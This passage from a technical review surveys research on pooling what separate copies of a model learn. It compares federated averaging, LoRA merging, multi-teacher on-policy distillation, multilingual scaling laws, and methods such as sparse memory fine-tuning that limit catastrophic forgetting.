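Duan and colleagues attribute the differences to pretraining. π0.5 was pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data and SmolVLA on only about 100, so SmolVLA's workers had to move further from their common starting point. That fits the theory of drift, but SmolVLA is also about a seventh the size of π0.5, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

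Two alternatives to plain averaging didn't help π0.5. One, FedProx, which penalises workers for moving away from the shared weights, reached 94.25%. But π0.5 already matched pooled training, so there was little drift to correct, and SmolVLA would have been a better test.

Even π0.5 did worse with federated averaging than with pooled training when it was trained across different sites to stack coloured cubes with real robots. With two sites, pooled training succeeded 70.8% of the time and federated averaging 55.0%. With three sites, the figures were 67.8% and 43.3%. The arms were the same model, but their calibration differed so much that one wrist joint's recorded positions were about 102 degrees apart at two of the sites. The federated model usually reached the right cube but couldn't grip or place it precisely. Contradictions between the sites can't explain the whole shortfall, because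 pooled training did better with the same demonstrations.

When the researchers swapped the positions of objects in the simulation, however, π0.5 succeeded 43.25% of the time after federated averaging and 22.5% after pooled training. Duan and colleagues suggest that averaging cancels out layouts that individual copies of the model memorised. If they are right, averaging could also cancel out useful details that only one copy learned, such as a client's unusual procedure.

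### Averaging small adapters

Sending all of π0.5's weights takes 7.24 gigabytes per round. LoRA reduced this to 0.24 gigabytes without lowering π0.5's success rate, but SmolVLA's success rate fell from 75.25% to 55.25% with LoRA.

LoRA can also make averaging less accurate. It represents each change to a weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, and many federated methods average these two factors separately. *Dysco* (2026) points out that multiplying the averaged factors creates terms that combine one worker's first factor with another worker's second. Suppose each factor is a single number, and one worker learns 1 × 1 while another learns −1 × −1. Both changes equal 1, but each factor averages to zero, so the merged change is also zero. Averaging the products would avoid this, although the result may no longer fit in an adapter of the original size.

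In several recent experiments, workers train on different language tasks, but the tasks are few and short. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) fine-tuned 7-billion-weight models with eight workers, each on one of eight tasks, and compared its method with other federated methods. *Task-Centric Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026) used four tasks and 600 training examples per worker. It also tested workers that each had two or all four tasks, since a real worker's data may not fit a single category. These experiments help in choosing a federated method, but they are far smaller than a collective that handles thousands of kinds of work.

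### When a worker stops returning

These experiments make merge-and-diverge cycles look more promising than a single merge, especially for large pretrained models that are averaged often. How often a collective would need to average its copies depends on how far their weights move between merges. A night of light training might change the weights less than 500 steps of DiLoCo would, while a month of intensive training might change them much more. Reinforcement learning usually changes weights less, so it may cause less drift, but none of these experiments used it.

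These experiments also continued training on most workers' data. DiLoCo's workers trained on the same groups of text throughout, and Duan and colleagues' workers kept their five tasks. By contrast, an agent that finishes a project and moves to another no longer pulls the average back towards what it learned. In the two-worker example, if the first worker leaves after the pair has reached −0.82, the second moves the weight to −1, and the first worker's loss rises from 1.65 to 2. To prevent this, a collective would have to replay old work in later rounds or protect it in another way.

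## Experiments that distil several specialists into one model

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation combines specialists through their outputs, without averaging their weights. It has five steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a base model on broad material and make several copies of the result.
2. They train each copy by reinforcement learning in one domain and then freeze it. These specialists become the teachers.
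3. The student starts as another copy of the same model. It receives prompts from all the domains and writes an answer to each.
4. A program sends each answer to the specialist for that prompt's domain. The specialist reads the answer and, at every position, computes its own probabilities for the next token.
5. A training step moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's, and the student answers new prompts.

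The program needs each prompt's domain to choose a teacher. In the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), for example, each prompt has a label from its source dataset, and the label determines the teacher.

The training step lowers the reverse KL divergence between the student and the specialist. If the student gives token v a probability of p(v) and the specialist gives it q(v), the divergence at that position is the sum of p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)) over all tokens. "Reverse" means that the sum is weighted by the student's probabilities rather than the specialist's. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and 0.51 when the student is split 50:50 between two tokens and the specialist 90:10.

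A version that needs less computation uses only the token that the student wrote, with log q − log p as its advantage. If the student gave that token a probability of 50% and the specialist gives it 10%, the advantage is −1.61. If the specialist gives it 90%, the advantage is +0.59. Distillation therefore gives each token its own advantage, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same one, so a correct step in a failed proof is penalised as much as the mistake.

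Supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' saved answers also gives feedback on every token, but it trains the student only to continue text that a specialist wrote. In use, the student has to continue its own text, including mistakes that no specialist would have made. Merging has a different weakness, which is that it applies every specialist's changes to every input. In distillation, the law specialist trains the student only on legal prompts, so the student doesn't have to resemble it when writing poems.

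### Comparison with the other routes

*MOPD* tested the main alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering. The table shows the percentage of each specialist's improvement over the starting model that the combined model kept.

| Method | Maths | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-teacher distillation | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 |
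| Joint reinforcement learning | 89 | 91 | 84 | 88 |
| Merging by task arithmetic | 72 | 100 | 84 | 86 |
| Fine-tuning on saved answers | 81 | 101 | 65 | 82 |
| Reinforcement learning in stages | 57 | 98 | 78 | 78 |
| Merging by plain averaging | 40 | 33 | 25 | 33 |

Distillation had the best average and no weak domain, but its lead over joint training was small. More than half of that lead came from software engineering, where the distilled model solved 50.4% of the tasks and the joint model 48.8%, a difference of eight tasks out of 500 with one attempt at each. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the distilled and joint models were also too close to rank.

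Distillation levelled off after about 25,000 attempts in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while joint training needed at least 150,000 in each domain. The distillation figures exclude the specialists' own training, which took another 150,000 to 175,000 attempts per domain.

The benefit of training the student on its own answers is less clear. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined five specialists in tasks with images and text. The student averaged 69.8 when it trained on its own answers (on-policy distillation) and 68.6 when it trained on fixed answers from the specialists. The paper also cites Xie and colleagues, who found that well-tuned training on fixed answers matched on-policy distillation for text specialists.

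### Keeping the teachers close to the student

A teacher that is better at a task can produce a worse student. *MOPD* replaced the maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at maths but had not branched from the student. The divergence per token between teacher and student started at 0.19, compared with 0.04 for the original specialist. With the single-token version of the loss, which takes less compute, the student's average on two years of AIME fell from 50.0 before distillation to 48.6. With a version that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed around step 18 and the student ended up solving less than 1% of the problems.

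The likely reason is that an unfamiliar teacher gives low probabilities to much of what the student writes. Its feedback then mostly lowers the probability of the student's own tokens and does little to guide the student to a better answer. Surprisingly, the collapse in maths did not harm software engineering, which scored 51.2%, and instruction following fell by only 3.5 points.

Outside teachers don't always cause a collapse. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B without one, and the student reached 99% of the teacher's score on the kinds of problem used in training.

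A shared origin does not guarantee success either. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, started six specialists from one 35-billion-weight model and gave each extensive supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Plain distillation recovered only 30.0% of the specialists' average improvement, less than the 42.3% from merging with TIES. The difference is small in absolute terms, because the full improvement was only 3.6 points, from 70.1 to 73.7.

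Their own recipe recovered 91.3%. It starts the student from the average of the original model and all six specialists, and uses prompts that a specialist gets right and the original model gets wrong. The loss weights each specialist equally. A frozen copy of the averaged model acts as an extra teacher on prompts the original model could already handle. The table shows the effect of changing one part at a time.

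| Change to the recipe | Improvement recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3 |
| Choose prompts at random | 77.4 |
| Start from the original model | 71.4 |
| Remove the frozen copy | 60.8 |
| Give every token equal weight | 60.7 |

Training on random prompts reduced the distillation loss further, but the student learned less, probably because it already agreed with the specialists on most of those prompts. In Chang and colleagues' work, the loss also kept falling between 50 and 200 updates while the student's scores stayed flat. A developer therefore can't use the loss alone to judge whether the student has learned the specialists' skills.

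General reasoning still lagged, so Liang and colleagues averaged the general-reasoning specialist into the student again and distilled for ten more updates. This raised the recovery to 97.0% but interfered with domain reasoning. The student's score in that domain fell from 100.2% of the specialist's to 96.6% when the domain-reasoning specialist was not also used as a teacher during those updates, and to 98.9% when it was.

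The training method affects how far specialists move from their starting model. In *TRAIN4MERGE*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three specialists from the same model to operate a phone, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with reinforcement learning, and one with both in sequence. Each succeeded on about 23% of the tasks.

| Specialist's training | Distance its weights moved | Specialist's success (%) | Student's success (%) |
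|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2.27 | 22.8 | 19.9 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 1.77 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 23.4 | 24.2 |

Specialists that stayed closer to the shared starting point produced better students. Each score comes from 351 attempts, so chance could account for a few points, but reinforcement learning also produced the better teacher in geometry and in locating items on a screen. When all three domains were combined, the student taught by reinforcement-learning specialists recovered 138% of their improvement, while the student taught by supervised specialists recovered 85%. These percentages differ partly because the supervised specialists had improved more to begin with. The two students' average scores were only about a point apart, at 60.0 and 59.0.

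### Starting from a merge

Merging moves the student closer to its teachers with little compute. Chang and colleagues' merged model scored 67.6 before any distillation, about what the base model reached after 200 distillation updates. Fifty updates raised the merged model to 69.8, close to the 70.9 a model would score by matching the best specialist in every domain.

Two of the five specialists in this merge had already trained on many domains, which gave it an advantage. One of them alone scored 68.4 across all five domains, more than the merge. However, starting from a merge also worked better in a second test, which used four narrow specialists. After 100 updates, the student that started from the merge was 1.4 points ahead of one that started from the strongest specialist.

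*No Pain, More Gain* (2026) repeatedly combines merging and distillation, because a teacher's feedback becomes less reliable as the teacher and student diverge. When Liang and colleagues tested this method, it recovered 79.8% of their specialists' improvement, more than any other earlier method they tried.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, dispense with the training run altogether. They choose the weights of each layer so that it reproduces each specialist's output as closely as possible on the inputs that the specialist's own layer receives. The closest fit, in squared error, has an exact formula. For a single weight that two specialists changed by Δ₁ and Δ₂, it is

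Δ = (G₁Δ₁ + G₂Δ₂)/(G₁ + G₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the average squared inputs to that weight in each specialist. Suppose the maths specialist raised the weight by 1 and its inputs there have an average square of 9, while the code specialist left the weight alone and has an average square of 1. The formula then raises the weight by 0.9, whereas plain averaging would raise it by 0.5. The full version uses matrices and can preserve both specialists' changes exactly if their inputs lie in separate directions. Interference arises only where the inputs overlap.

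On seven maths and code benchmarks, the fused model averaged 61.1, compared with 59.8 for the maths specialist and 53.6 for the code specialist. Both averages were relatively easy to beat because each specialist was weak in the other's domain. Combining the maths specialist's maths scores with the code specialist's code scores gives an average of 62.8. The fused model kept about 94% of that combination's improvement over the base model.

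The choice of text mattered a great deal. Some of the maths specialist's answers repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, so a few bad answers supplied a large share of the tokens. When Yang and colleagues included these answers, the fused model did no better on AIME 2025 than one made by task arithmetic, even though it predicted the specialist's tokens much more accurately. The method has been tested with only two specialists, and task arithmetic did just as well on the easier benchmarks.

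### When one teacher dominates

Even when each prompt goes to the right specialist, one specialist's feedback can change the shared weights much more than another's. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), a student with several teachers did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, and it gained little of the maths specialist's advantage. Feedback on instruction following varied several times as widely as feedback on maths, so it dominated the updates. Rescaling each domain's feedback by its spread helped, mainly by reducing the influence of the instruction-following feedback.

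Answer length can have a similar effect. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, answers to business tasks that required tools averaged 5,400 tokens, while answers to image-perception tasks averaged 1,100. Plain distillation weights every token equally, so each business answer had about five times the influence of an image answer. The score on the business tasks still fell from 72.9 to 69.3, so greater influence on the weights did not lead to more learning, as with the large code gradients in joint reinforcement learning.

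No balancing rule has worked in every experiment. When Liang and colleagues added a version of the rescaling to their own recipe, recovery fell by 12.5 percentage points. Chang and colleagues got slightly better results after removing three balancing mechanisms that an earlier method had introduced. They also weighted all tokens equally without the damage that Liang and colleagues saw. Chang and colleagues' specialists were probably easier to combine, since a simple merge already recovered most of the improvement.

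### Students that outperform their teachers

Ordinary distillation trains a student to match its teachers, which is a drawback if the student could surpass them. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) instead use the teachers to speed up the student's own reinforcement learning. The teachers were four specialists with 4 billion weights each, every one trained on a single kind of puzzle, and the student had 8 billion weights.

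At each token, the method compares the specialist with the version of itself from before reinforcement learning. The difference gives a direction d, scaled to length 1, in which training changed the specialist's preferences. The student's own gradient g comes from a program that checks its answers. The method strengthens the part of g that lies along d:

new g = g + λ(d·g)d

With the default λ of 0.5 and d = (1, 0), a g of (0.4, 0.3) gives a new gradient of (0.6, 0.3). A g of (−0.4, 0.3) gives (−0.6, 0.3), so the method also strengthens moves away from the teacher when the checked answers support them. Where g is zero, the new gradient is also zero, so the method never trains the model simply to imitate the teacher.

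The student averaged 58.77, 14.12 points above the specialists and 11.09 above joint reinforcement learning. Ordinary multi-teacher distillation reached 43.10, below both. The student is larger than the specialists, which gives it an advantage in that comparison. The scores for the trained students are also averages over five points during training, so they reflect how fast a student learns as well as its final result.

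Park and colleagues' 8-billion-weight students that learned one puzzle each by the same method provide a fairer test of interference. They averaged 55.18. The combined student beat the single-puzzle students on three of the four puzzles with about half as much practice on each, so there was little sign of negative transfer. However, the method needs a way to check the student's attempts automatically, and it has no successful attempt to reinforce when they all fail on a problem.

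### Skills that the prompts don't cover

A distilled model can match its specialists on the training tasks and still get worse elsewhere. Wang and colleagues trained three specialists on different sets of maths problems and distilled combinations of them into Qwen3-8B. The distilled models did well on the easier benchmarks, but on harder competition problems they scored an average of 11.2 points below the original model. Joint reinforcement learning caused a larger drop of 15.7 points.

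Some of the loss came from the specialists, which had also become worse at hard problems. But when the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which was better than the student at hard problems, the student still fell 3.0 points below its starting score. Replacing a tenth of the school-level training problems with more varied ones eliminated the loss, so the narrow prompts had caused much of it.

Combining two skills in one task was even harder. One student learned from a coding teacher and a teacher skilled with long documents. It improved at both skills, but on questions about long pieces of code it still scored 44, while its teachers scored 50 and 58. Across three such pairings, students scored about 24% below the better teacher on the combined task. Joint reinforcement learning fell short by a similar amount, so this is not a weakness of distillation alone. A collective would face the same problem if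 one copy learned a client's filing system, another learned a new tax rule, and a job required both.

Sometimes a teacher's training prompts are unavailable. In *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried to restore general skills that a model had lost while learning role-play. Its average on general benchmarks had fallen from 53.4 to 30.9. They used the model from before role-play training as the general teacher, but its training prompts were unknown, so they used 10,000 public prompts instead.

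Plain distillation raised the average only to 43.8, recovering a little over half of the loss. The gradients for recovering general skills mostly conflicted with those for preserving role-play. Alternating between the two goals and concentrating on the answers where teacher and student differed most raised the average to 49.1, with no loss in role-play. In a second experiment, medical training had cut a model's instruction-following score from 84.7 to 49.0. Plain distillation failed to improve it, giving a score of 48.1, even though the teacher still had the skill.

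### What pooling by distillation would require

Domain labels are easy to obtain during training because the job each copy in a collective did is known. In use, though, the student has to infer the task from the request. Distillation can't help when the request lacks the information needed to identify the task, as with the two clients who want different date formats.

Distillation, like Ramesh and colleagues' extra training before a merge, needs clients' requests or good substitutes for every lesson, though not correct answers. If each of a thousand kinds of work took 25,000 attempts, as instruction following did in *MOPD*, the student would need 25 million. A narrow lesson might take far fewer, but these experiments used at most six specialists and don't show how few would be enough.

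Every specialist must stay available until the student has learned from it. At two bytes per weight, a 30-billion-weight specialist takes 60 gigabytes, so a thousand would take 60 terabytes. Chang and colleagues kept idle specialists in ordinary computer memory and loaded them one domain at a time. Storing each specialist as a small adapter would take much less space.

Adding anything learned later then requires another training run. Copies that continued from the old weights would also diverge further from the new student, making it harder for the student to learn from them, so the developer would probably have to replace them with copies of the student after each round. *MOPD* tested one repeat round, in which new specialists in maths and instruction following, branched from the distilled student, taught it again. The student's average share of the original specialists' improvement rose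 from 94% to 99%. The second round included no teacher or training tasks for software engineering, and the student's score there barely changed, from 50.4% to 50.2%.

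## Experiments that vary model size, number of tasks and how much is shared

One possible cause of interference is that a model lacks room for everything it must learn. If that is the main cause, a larger model should solve the problem. Researchers have tested this longest on languages, because developers have long wanted one model that handles many of them. In 2020, Conneau and colleagues described a "curse of multilinguality", in which a model of fixed size gets worse at each language as developers add more.

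Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained translation models of four sizes. They compared each model's loss on one language pair with the loss of a same-sized model trained only on that pair. English to Spanish had 15 million sentence pairs, a fifth of the training data. Training on the other languages made English-to-Spanish translation much worse in models with 11 or 44 million weights, did no harm at 176 million, and clearly helped at about 700 million.

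Interference depended on the size of the model relative to the amount of data. Other languages began to hurt a model with 176 million weights and 15.2 million Spanish pairs at the same point as one with 44 million weights and 3.8 million pairs. Both have about 12 weights per Spanish pair. This fits the results of Xin and colleagues, whose small models had plenty of data and still showed a trade-off between French and Chinese.

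Part of the interference came from how training was divided among the languages. Developers often increase the share given to languages with little data by setting a "temperature" T, which makes each language's share of training proportional to its share of the data raised to the power 1/T. If French has 40 million sentence pairs and Romanian 400,000, Romanian gets 1% of training at T = 1 and 28% at T = 5. Many researchers had used 5 by default. In the two larger models, Shaham and colleagues found that 1 or 2 often worked better, both for languages with a lot of data and for those with little.

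### How fast a model must grow

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, used 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights, to study how languages affect one another. They fitted this formula for the loss on one language:

loss = L∞ + A·K^0.11/N^α + B·K^(−0.04)/D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in that language. L∞, A, B, α and β are constants. The 0.11 means that each extra language takes up some of the model's capacity. The −0.04 means that training on other languages also helps the model learn each one, so each needs slightly less text of its own.

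To serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any, a model needs 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total, so each language has 32% less text than before. Compute rises 3.8-fold, almost in proportion to the number of languages.

Extrapolating to a thousand times as many languages gives about 5 times the weights and 150 times the text. That is encouraging for a collective, but languages are a favourable case because they describe the same world, and much of what a model learns in one applies in another. The private procedures of a thousand clients probably have less in common.

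Longpre and colleagues also found plenty of interference at 2 billion weights. They trained models on two languages in equal parts and counted the tokens each needed to match a single-language model trained on 42 billion tokens. A score of zero means the bilingual model needed twice as many, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. A negative score means it needed more. The average was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. How much one language helped another didn't predict how much it was helped in return, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs.

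One likely reason Shaham and colleagues saw no harm in a model a tenth of that size is that their models went over the same sentence pairs many times. Training on other languages could then help by reducing overfitting, as auxiliary tasks did in some of the image experiments. A model with a steady supply of new text benefits less from this.

### Whether many tasks are safer than few

*Muppet* (2021) trained language models on a collection of tasks before fine-tuning them on the task of interest. The results suggested a threshold in the number of tasks, since a few made the final model worse, but adding more beyond about 15 kept improving it. *ExT5*, from the same year, mixed 107 supervised tasks into pretraining and also beat a comparable model trained without them.

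A larger collection of tasks usually brings more data, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the number of tasks. To separate the two, Shaham and colleagues kept the total amount of non-Spanish data fixed and divided it among 1, 4 or 14 languages. Having more languages helped a little when there were few Spanish examples. With the full Spanish data and larger models, the number of languages hardly mattered.

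When one language dominates, a model may not learn to use the task label that indicates which language to produce. If so, having few tasks can hurt performance even when the model has enough capacity for all of them.

In the *ATLAS* experiments, by contrast, the loss rose steadily as languages were added and never began to fall. But the total amount of text was fixed, so each new language left less text for the others. A developer therefore can't count on reaching a safe number of tasks, because the result depends on whether each new task brings its own data and computing budget.

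### Whether larger models forget less

In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found that larger image classifiers forgot less. They pretrained networks on about 14 million images, then trained them on five classes of object, followed by five others. A network with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%.

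Model size had no clear effect on how much networks without pretraining forgot. The researchers also stopped the pretrained networks' training on the first task early, to match the accuracy of networks trained from scratch, and the pretrained networks still forgot less. Better initial performance therefore can't explain the whole benefit of pretraining. In larger pretrained networks, the internal representations of different classes were closer to being at right angles to each other, which may have made it easier to change one without disturbing another.

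Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, seemed to find the opposite. They trained BLOOMZ language models on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, and tested their general abilities after each one. Domain knowledge scores fell by an average of 9.5% from their original level in a model with 1.1 billion weights, and by 18.4% in one with 7.1 billion.

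Most of the questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The smaller model started at 27.2%, so its score could drop only about 2 points before it was no better than guessing. The last column below shows how much of each model's initial lead over guessing was lost by the end.

| Test and model | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Reported forgetting (%) | Lead over guessing lost |
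|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge, 1.1 billion | 27.2 | 23.8 | 9.5 | All |
| Domain knowledge, 7.1 billion | 33.1 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 92% |
| Reading comprehension, 1.1 billion | 36.8 | 27.3 | 18.0 | 81% |
| Reading comprehension, 7.1 billion | 48.8 | 33.1 | 26.8 | 66% |

By this measure, the larger model kept slightly more. Luo and colleagues give much the same explanation, noting that the larger models started higher but final scores were similar at every size. The experiment therefore doesn't show that large models are more fragile, but 7 billion weights gave little protection, since the largest model lost nearly all the domain knowledge the test could detect.

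The two studies also trained their models differently. Ramasesh and colleagues tried many learning rates at each model size and compared the best trade-offs between the old task and the new one, while Luo and colleagues used the same learning rate for every size of BLOOMZ. The new tasks in Luo's study were also much further from the models' old abilities than the sets of photographs in Ramasesh's study were from each other.

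Later evidence on language models doesn't show a general benefit from size either. Shenfeld and colleagues found that larger models started with better general skills but still lost a lot of them by the time supervised fine-tuning had made them good at science questions. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources. According to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), a key factor is how much a network's internal features change during training, which could explain why the effect of size differs so much between experiments.

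### Scaling laws for forgetting

When researchers hold the training recipe constant, size does seem to help. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on general text, and found that it closely followed

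forgetting = A·D^β/((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N the number of weights and p the proportion of pretraining text mixed in. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text.

For scientific papers, α is 0.74 and β is 0.30. Ignoring the small constant E, a model with ten times as many weights forgets 82% less, and ten times as much fine-tuning text doubles the forgetting. B is 544, so making 1% of the mixture pretraining text reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger. For mathematics problems, where B is about 9,000, the same 1% has the effect of making the model 92 times larger, and it takes far less compute.

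*A Deafening Silence* (2026) disputes that size itself protects against forgetting. In the Pythia family of language models, forgetting fell from 3.1 nats at 160 million weights to 0.10 at 12 billion. (A rise in loss of 3.1 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a twentieth of what it was, and a rise of 0.10 cuts it by about a tenth.) The paper attributes this decline to the largest models having received very little new text for their size. Forgetting returned with longer training.

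The formula from Bethune and colleagues implies that this can be only part of the explanation. If a model has ten times as many weights and trains on ten times as many new tokens of scientific papers, the formula still gives 64% less forgetting. But they tested no model with more than 1.27 billion weights, so the formula may not hold at 12 billion.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, provide the most direct evidence that a model can run out of capacity. They pretrained models with 6 million weights for different lengths of time and then taught them Spanish, with a KL penalty that discouraged changes to their existing behavior. After pretraining on 20 tokens per weight, a model could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per weight, it either learned too little Spanish under a strong penalty or forgot a great deal of English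 under a weak one.

Developers now often train small models for a very long time because they are cheap to run. Marek and colleagues cite examples with up to 60,000 tokens per weight. Such a model may be poorly suited to storing a collective's lessons, even if it is larger than an older model that had spare capacity.

In models with spare capacity, the penalty reduced forgetting much more than extra size did. It also worked with text the model had generated itself. Given only the marker that opens a document, a Llama model with a billion weights produced passages resembling its pretraining data. Penalising changes on those passages almost eliminated forgetting while the model learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. This could help a collective that can't keep its clients' data. However, it would do little to protect a procedure that only one client uses, because that procedure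 would rarely appear in text the model writes unprompted.

### When early training blocks later learning

A model that is too small can also have more trouble learning new tasks. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, first showed this with small image networks. They trained some on real images with random labels before the true task. Narrow networks never fully recovered, though they could learn the true task well if they started with it. Wide networks ended up almost as good with the random-label training as without it.

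The narrow networks had largely forgotten the random labels by then, so forgetting an earlier task doesn't necessarily free the capacity it used. They also shared more units between the two tasks than the wide networks did.

Harwani and Zheng trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. The first half of training used code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half was mostly English. At every size, these models were worse at English than models trained on English from the start. Size may not have helped because the larger models also received more data. The comparison models saw roughly twice as much English, so some of the gap may come from the amount of English rather than the order of training. The extra English may have made little difference, though, since Harwani and Zheng report that each half was largely long enough for training to converge.

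The remedy uses some training steps, 30% in the main experiments, for examples from data scheduled for later. It improved results on English in every comparison that used models with a billion weights, and it also lowered the combined loss on English and the earlier material. A collective could use it only for work it knows is coming.

### Separate weights for separate tasks

Developers can have different inputs use different weights instead of adding more weights that all tasks share. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, runs the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. A training step changes only the experts that ran, the router and the layers that every token uses.

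In a mixture-of-experts model, training on legal documents interferes less with poetry if the two go to different experts. But the router assigns each token separately, and its assignments need not follow task boundaries. Training can also change the router, which may then send old inputs to the wrong experts. In *One Step, One Lead*, the code score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, still fell during joint training.

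Giving each task its own LoRA adapter and keeping the base model frozen separates the tasks completely, so training on a later task can't damage what was learned from an earlier one. *CRLoMTL* tests a compromise on four vision tasks. It trains one adapter per task but fuses them after each round. It then tests the fused version on all four tasks and uses the errors to correct every adapter. At the end, it adds the fused update to the base, leaving a single set of weights.

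| Method | Average change relative to specialists (%) |
|---|---|
| One adapter shared by all tasks | −0.60 |
| Ordinary joint training of the whole network | +2.23 |
| Separate adapters, fused by averaging | +2.50 |
| Separate adapters, fused by *CRLoMTL*'s method | +2.77 |

A shortage of capacity probably doesn't explain why the shared adapter did worst. The fused update did better, even though by default it has half the rank (the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer) of each adapter it combines. Khan's experiments with emotions also suggested a training problem more than a lack of capacity.

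*CRLoMTL*'s fused model was 8% better than a specialist at estimating which way surfaces face but 2% worse at labelling parts of the human body, a case of negative transfer that doesn't show in the average. The paper also reports a 6.08% gain for a larger network, but its scores show that this figure compares the larger network with specialists built on the smaller one. The gain therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of sharing, and doesn't establish that size removes the conflict.

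### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried a much finer separation in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, which works like a mixture of a million tiny experts. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of numbers. For every token, the layer runs four searches, each finding the 32 keys that best match the input, and outputs a weighted sum of the corresponding values.

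Training every slot that a new fact activates still causes catastrophic forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore give each slot a score:

score = (share of the current lookups that use the slot) × log((1,000 + 1)/(b + 1))

where b is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also use it. Suppose two slots each receive 1% of the lookups. If all 1,000 ordinary batches use the first, its score is zero. If only nine use the second, its score is 0.046. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

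"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" reports an experiment in which a model learned 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and was then tested on a separate set of questions, Natural Questions. The three training methods taught the new facts about equally well, but scores on Natural Questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. Each method used the training algorithm that suited it best, but sparse memory fine-tuning also caused less forgetting when all three used the same one. It again caused less forgetting for the same amount of learning when the model learned from Wikipedia passages.

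The method may not scale as easily as these results suggest. Training 500 slots for each of 1,000 facts makes 500,000 changes in a memory of a million slots. At that rate, 100,000 facts would change each slot 50 times on average, and later facts could start to overwrite earlier ones. Using a larger memory or training fewer slots per fact would postpone this. In Lin and colleagues' examples, 25 to 100 slots were enough to answer a question.

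Lin and colleagues built the memory into the model before pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that were already pretrained and again found minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged mathematical reasoning. Both papers mainly tested factual questions, so they don't show whether a sparse update can hold a skill, such as debugging a large program. That matters more, because developers can already let a model look up facts.

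### What separation gives up

Tasks that don't share weights can't help one another. In one of Shaham and colleagues' experiments, Spanish made up only about 3% of the data, and training on the other languages still reduced the largest model's Spanish loss by more than 10%. Completely separate models would also need four times the weights and text to cover four times as many languages, while a shared model would need 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the text.

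Separate adapters on a shared base retain what the base model has already learned. In the *ATLAS* experiments, fine-tuning a multilingual model with 2 billion weights on one language beat training from scratch unless the developer could train on at least 144 billion tokens. Few clients could supply nearly that much data. But separate adapters don't provide the intended benefit of pooling, because what one adapter learns doesn't reach the others.

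For a job that needs two skills, the system has to choose and load both adapters. Adding them together is a form of weight merging, so the interference avoided by training them separately can return when the model is used.

### What more room can and can't fix

For a thousand clients, storage is probably not the main obstacle. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 30 billion weights could hold 60 to 120 billion bits. If each client's procedures contained a megabyte of information that the model couldn't infer, a thousand clients would need 8 billion bits, or 7% to 13% of the total. A million clients would need about 70 to 130 times what the model could hold. Pretraining also uses some of this capacity.

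Interference caused by too little capacity therefore shrinks as models grow, as long as the training data don't grow just as fast. The best evidence comes from the translation models and from Marek and colleagues' saturated models. Larger models also merged better in Yadav and colleagues' experiments, and the smallest robot model forgot far more than the large one.

Forgetting is harder to fix with size when a model trains on new tasks without any protection for the old ones. A larger model has more ways to learn a new task without losing an old one, but a loss computed only on the new task doesn't favour them. Replay and KL penalties do favour them, which is probably why small amounts of either can reduce forgetting more than a large increase in size.

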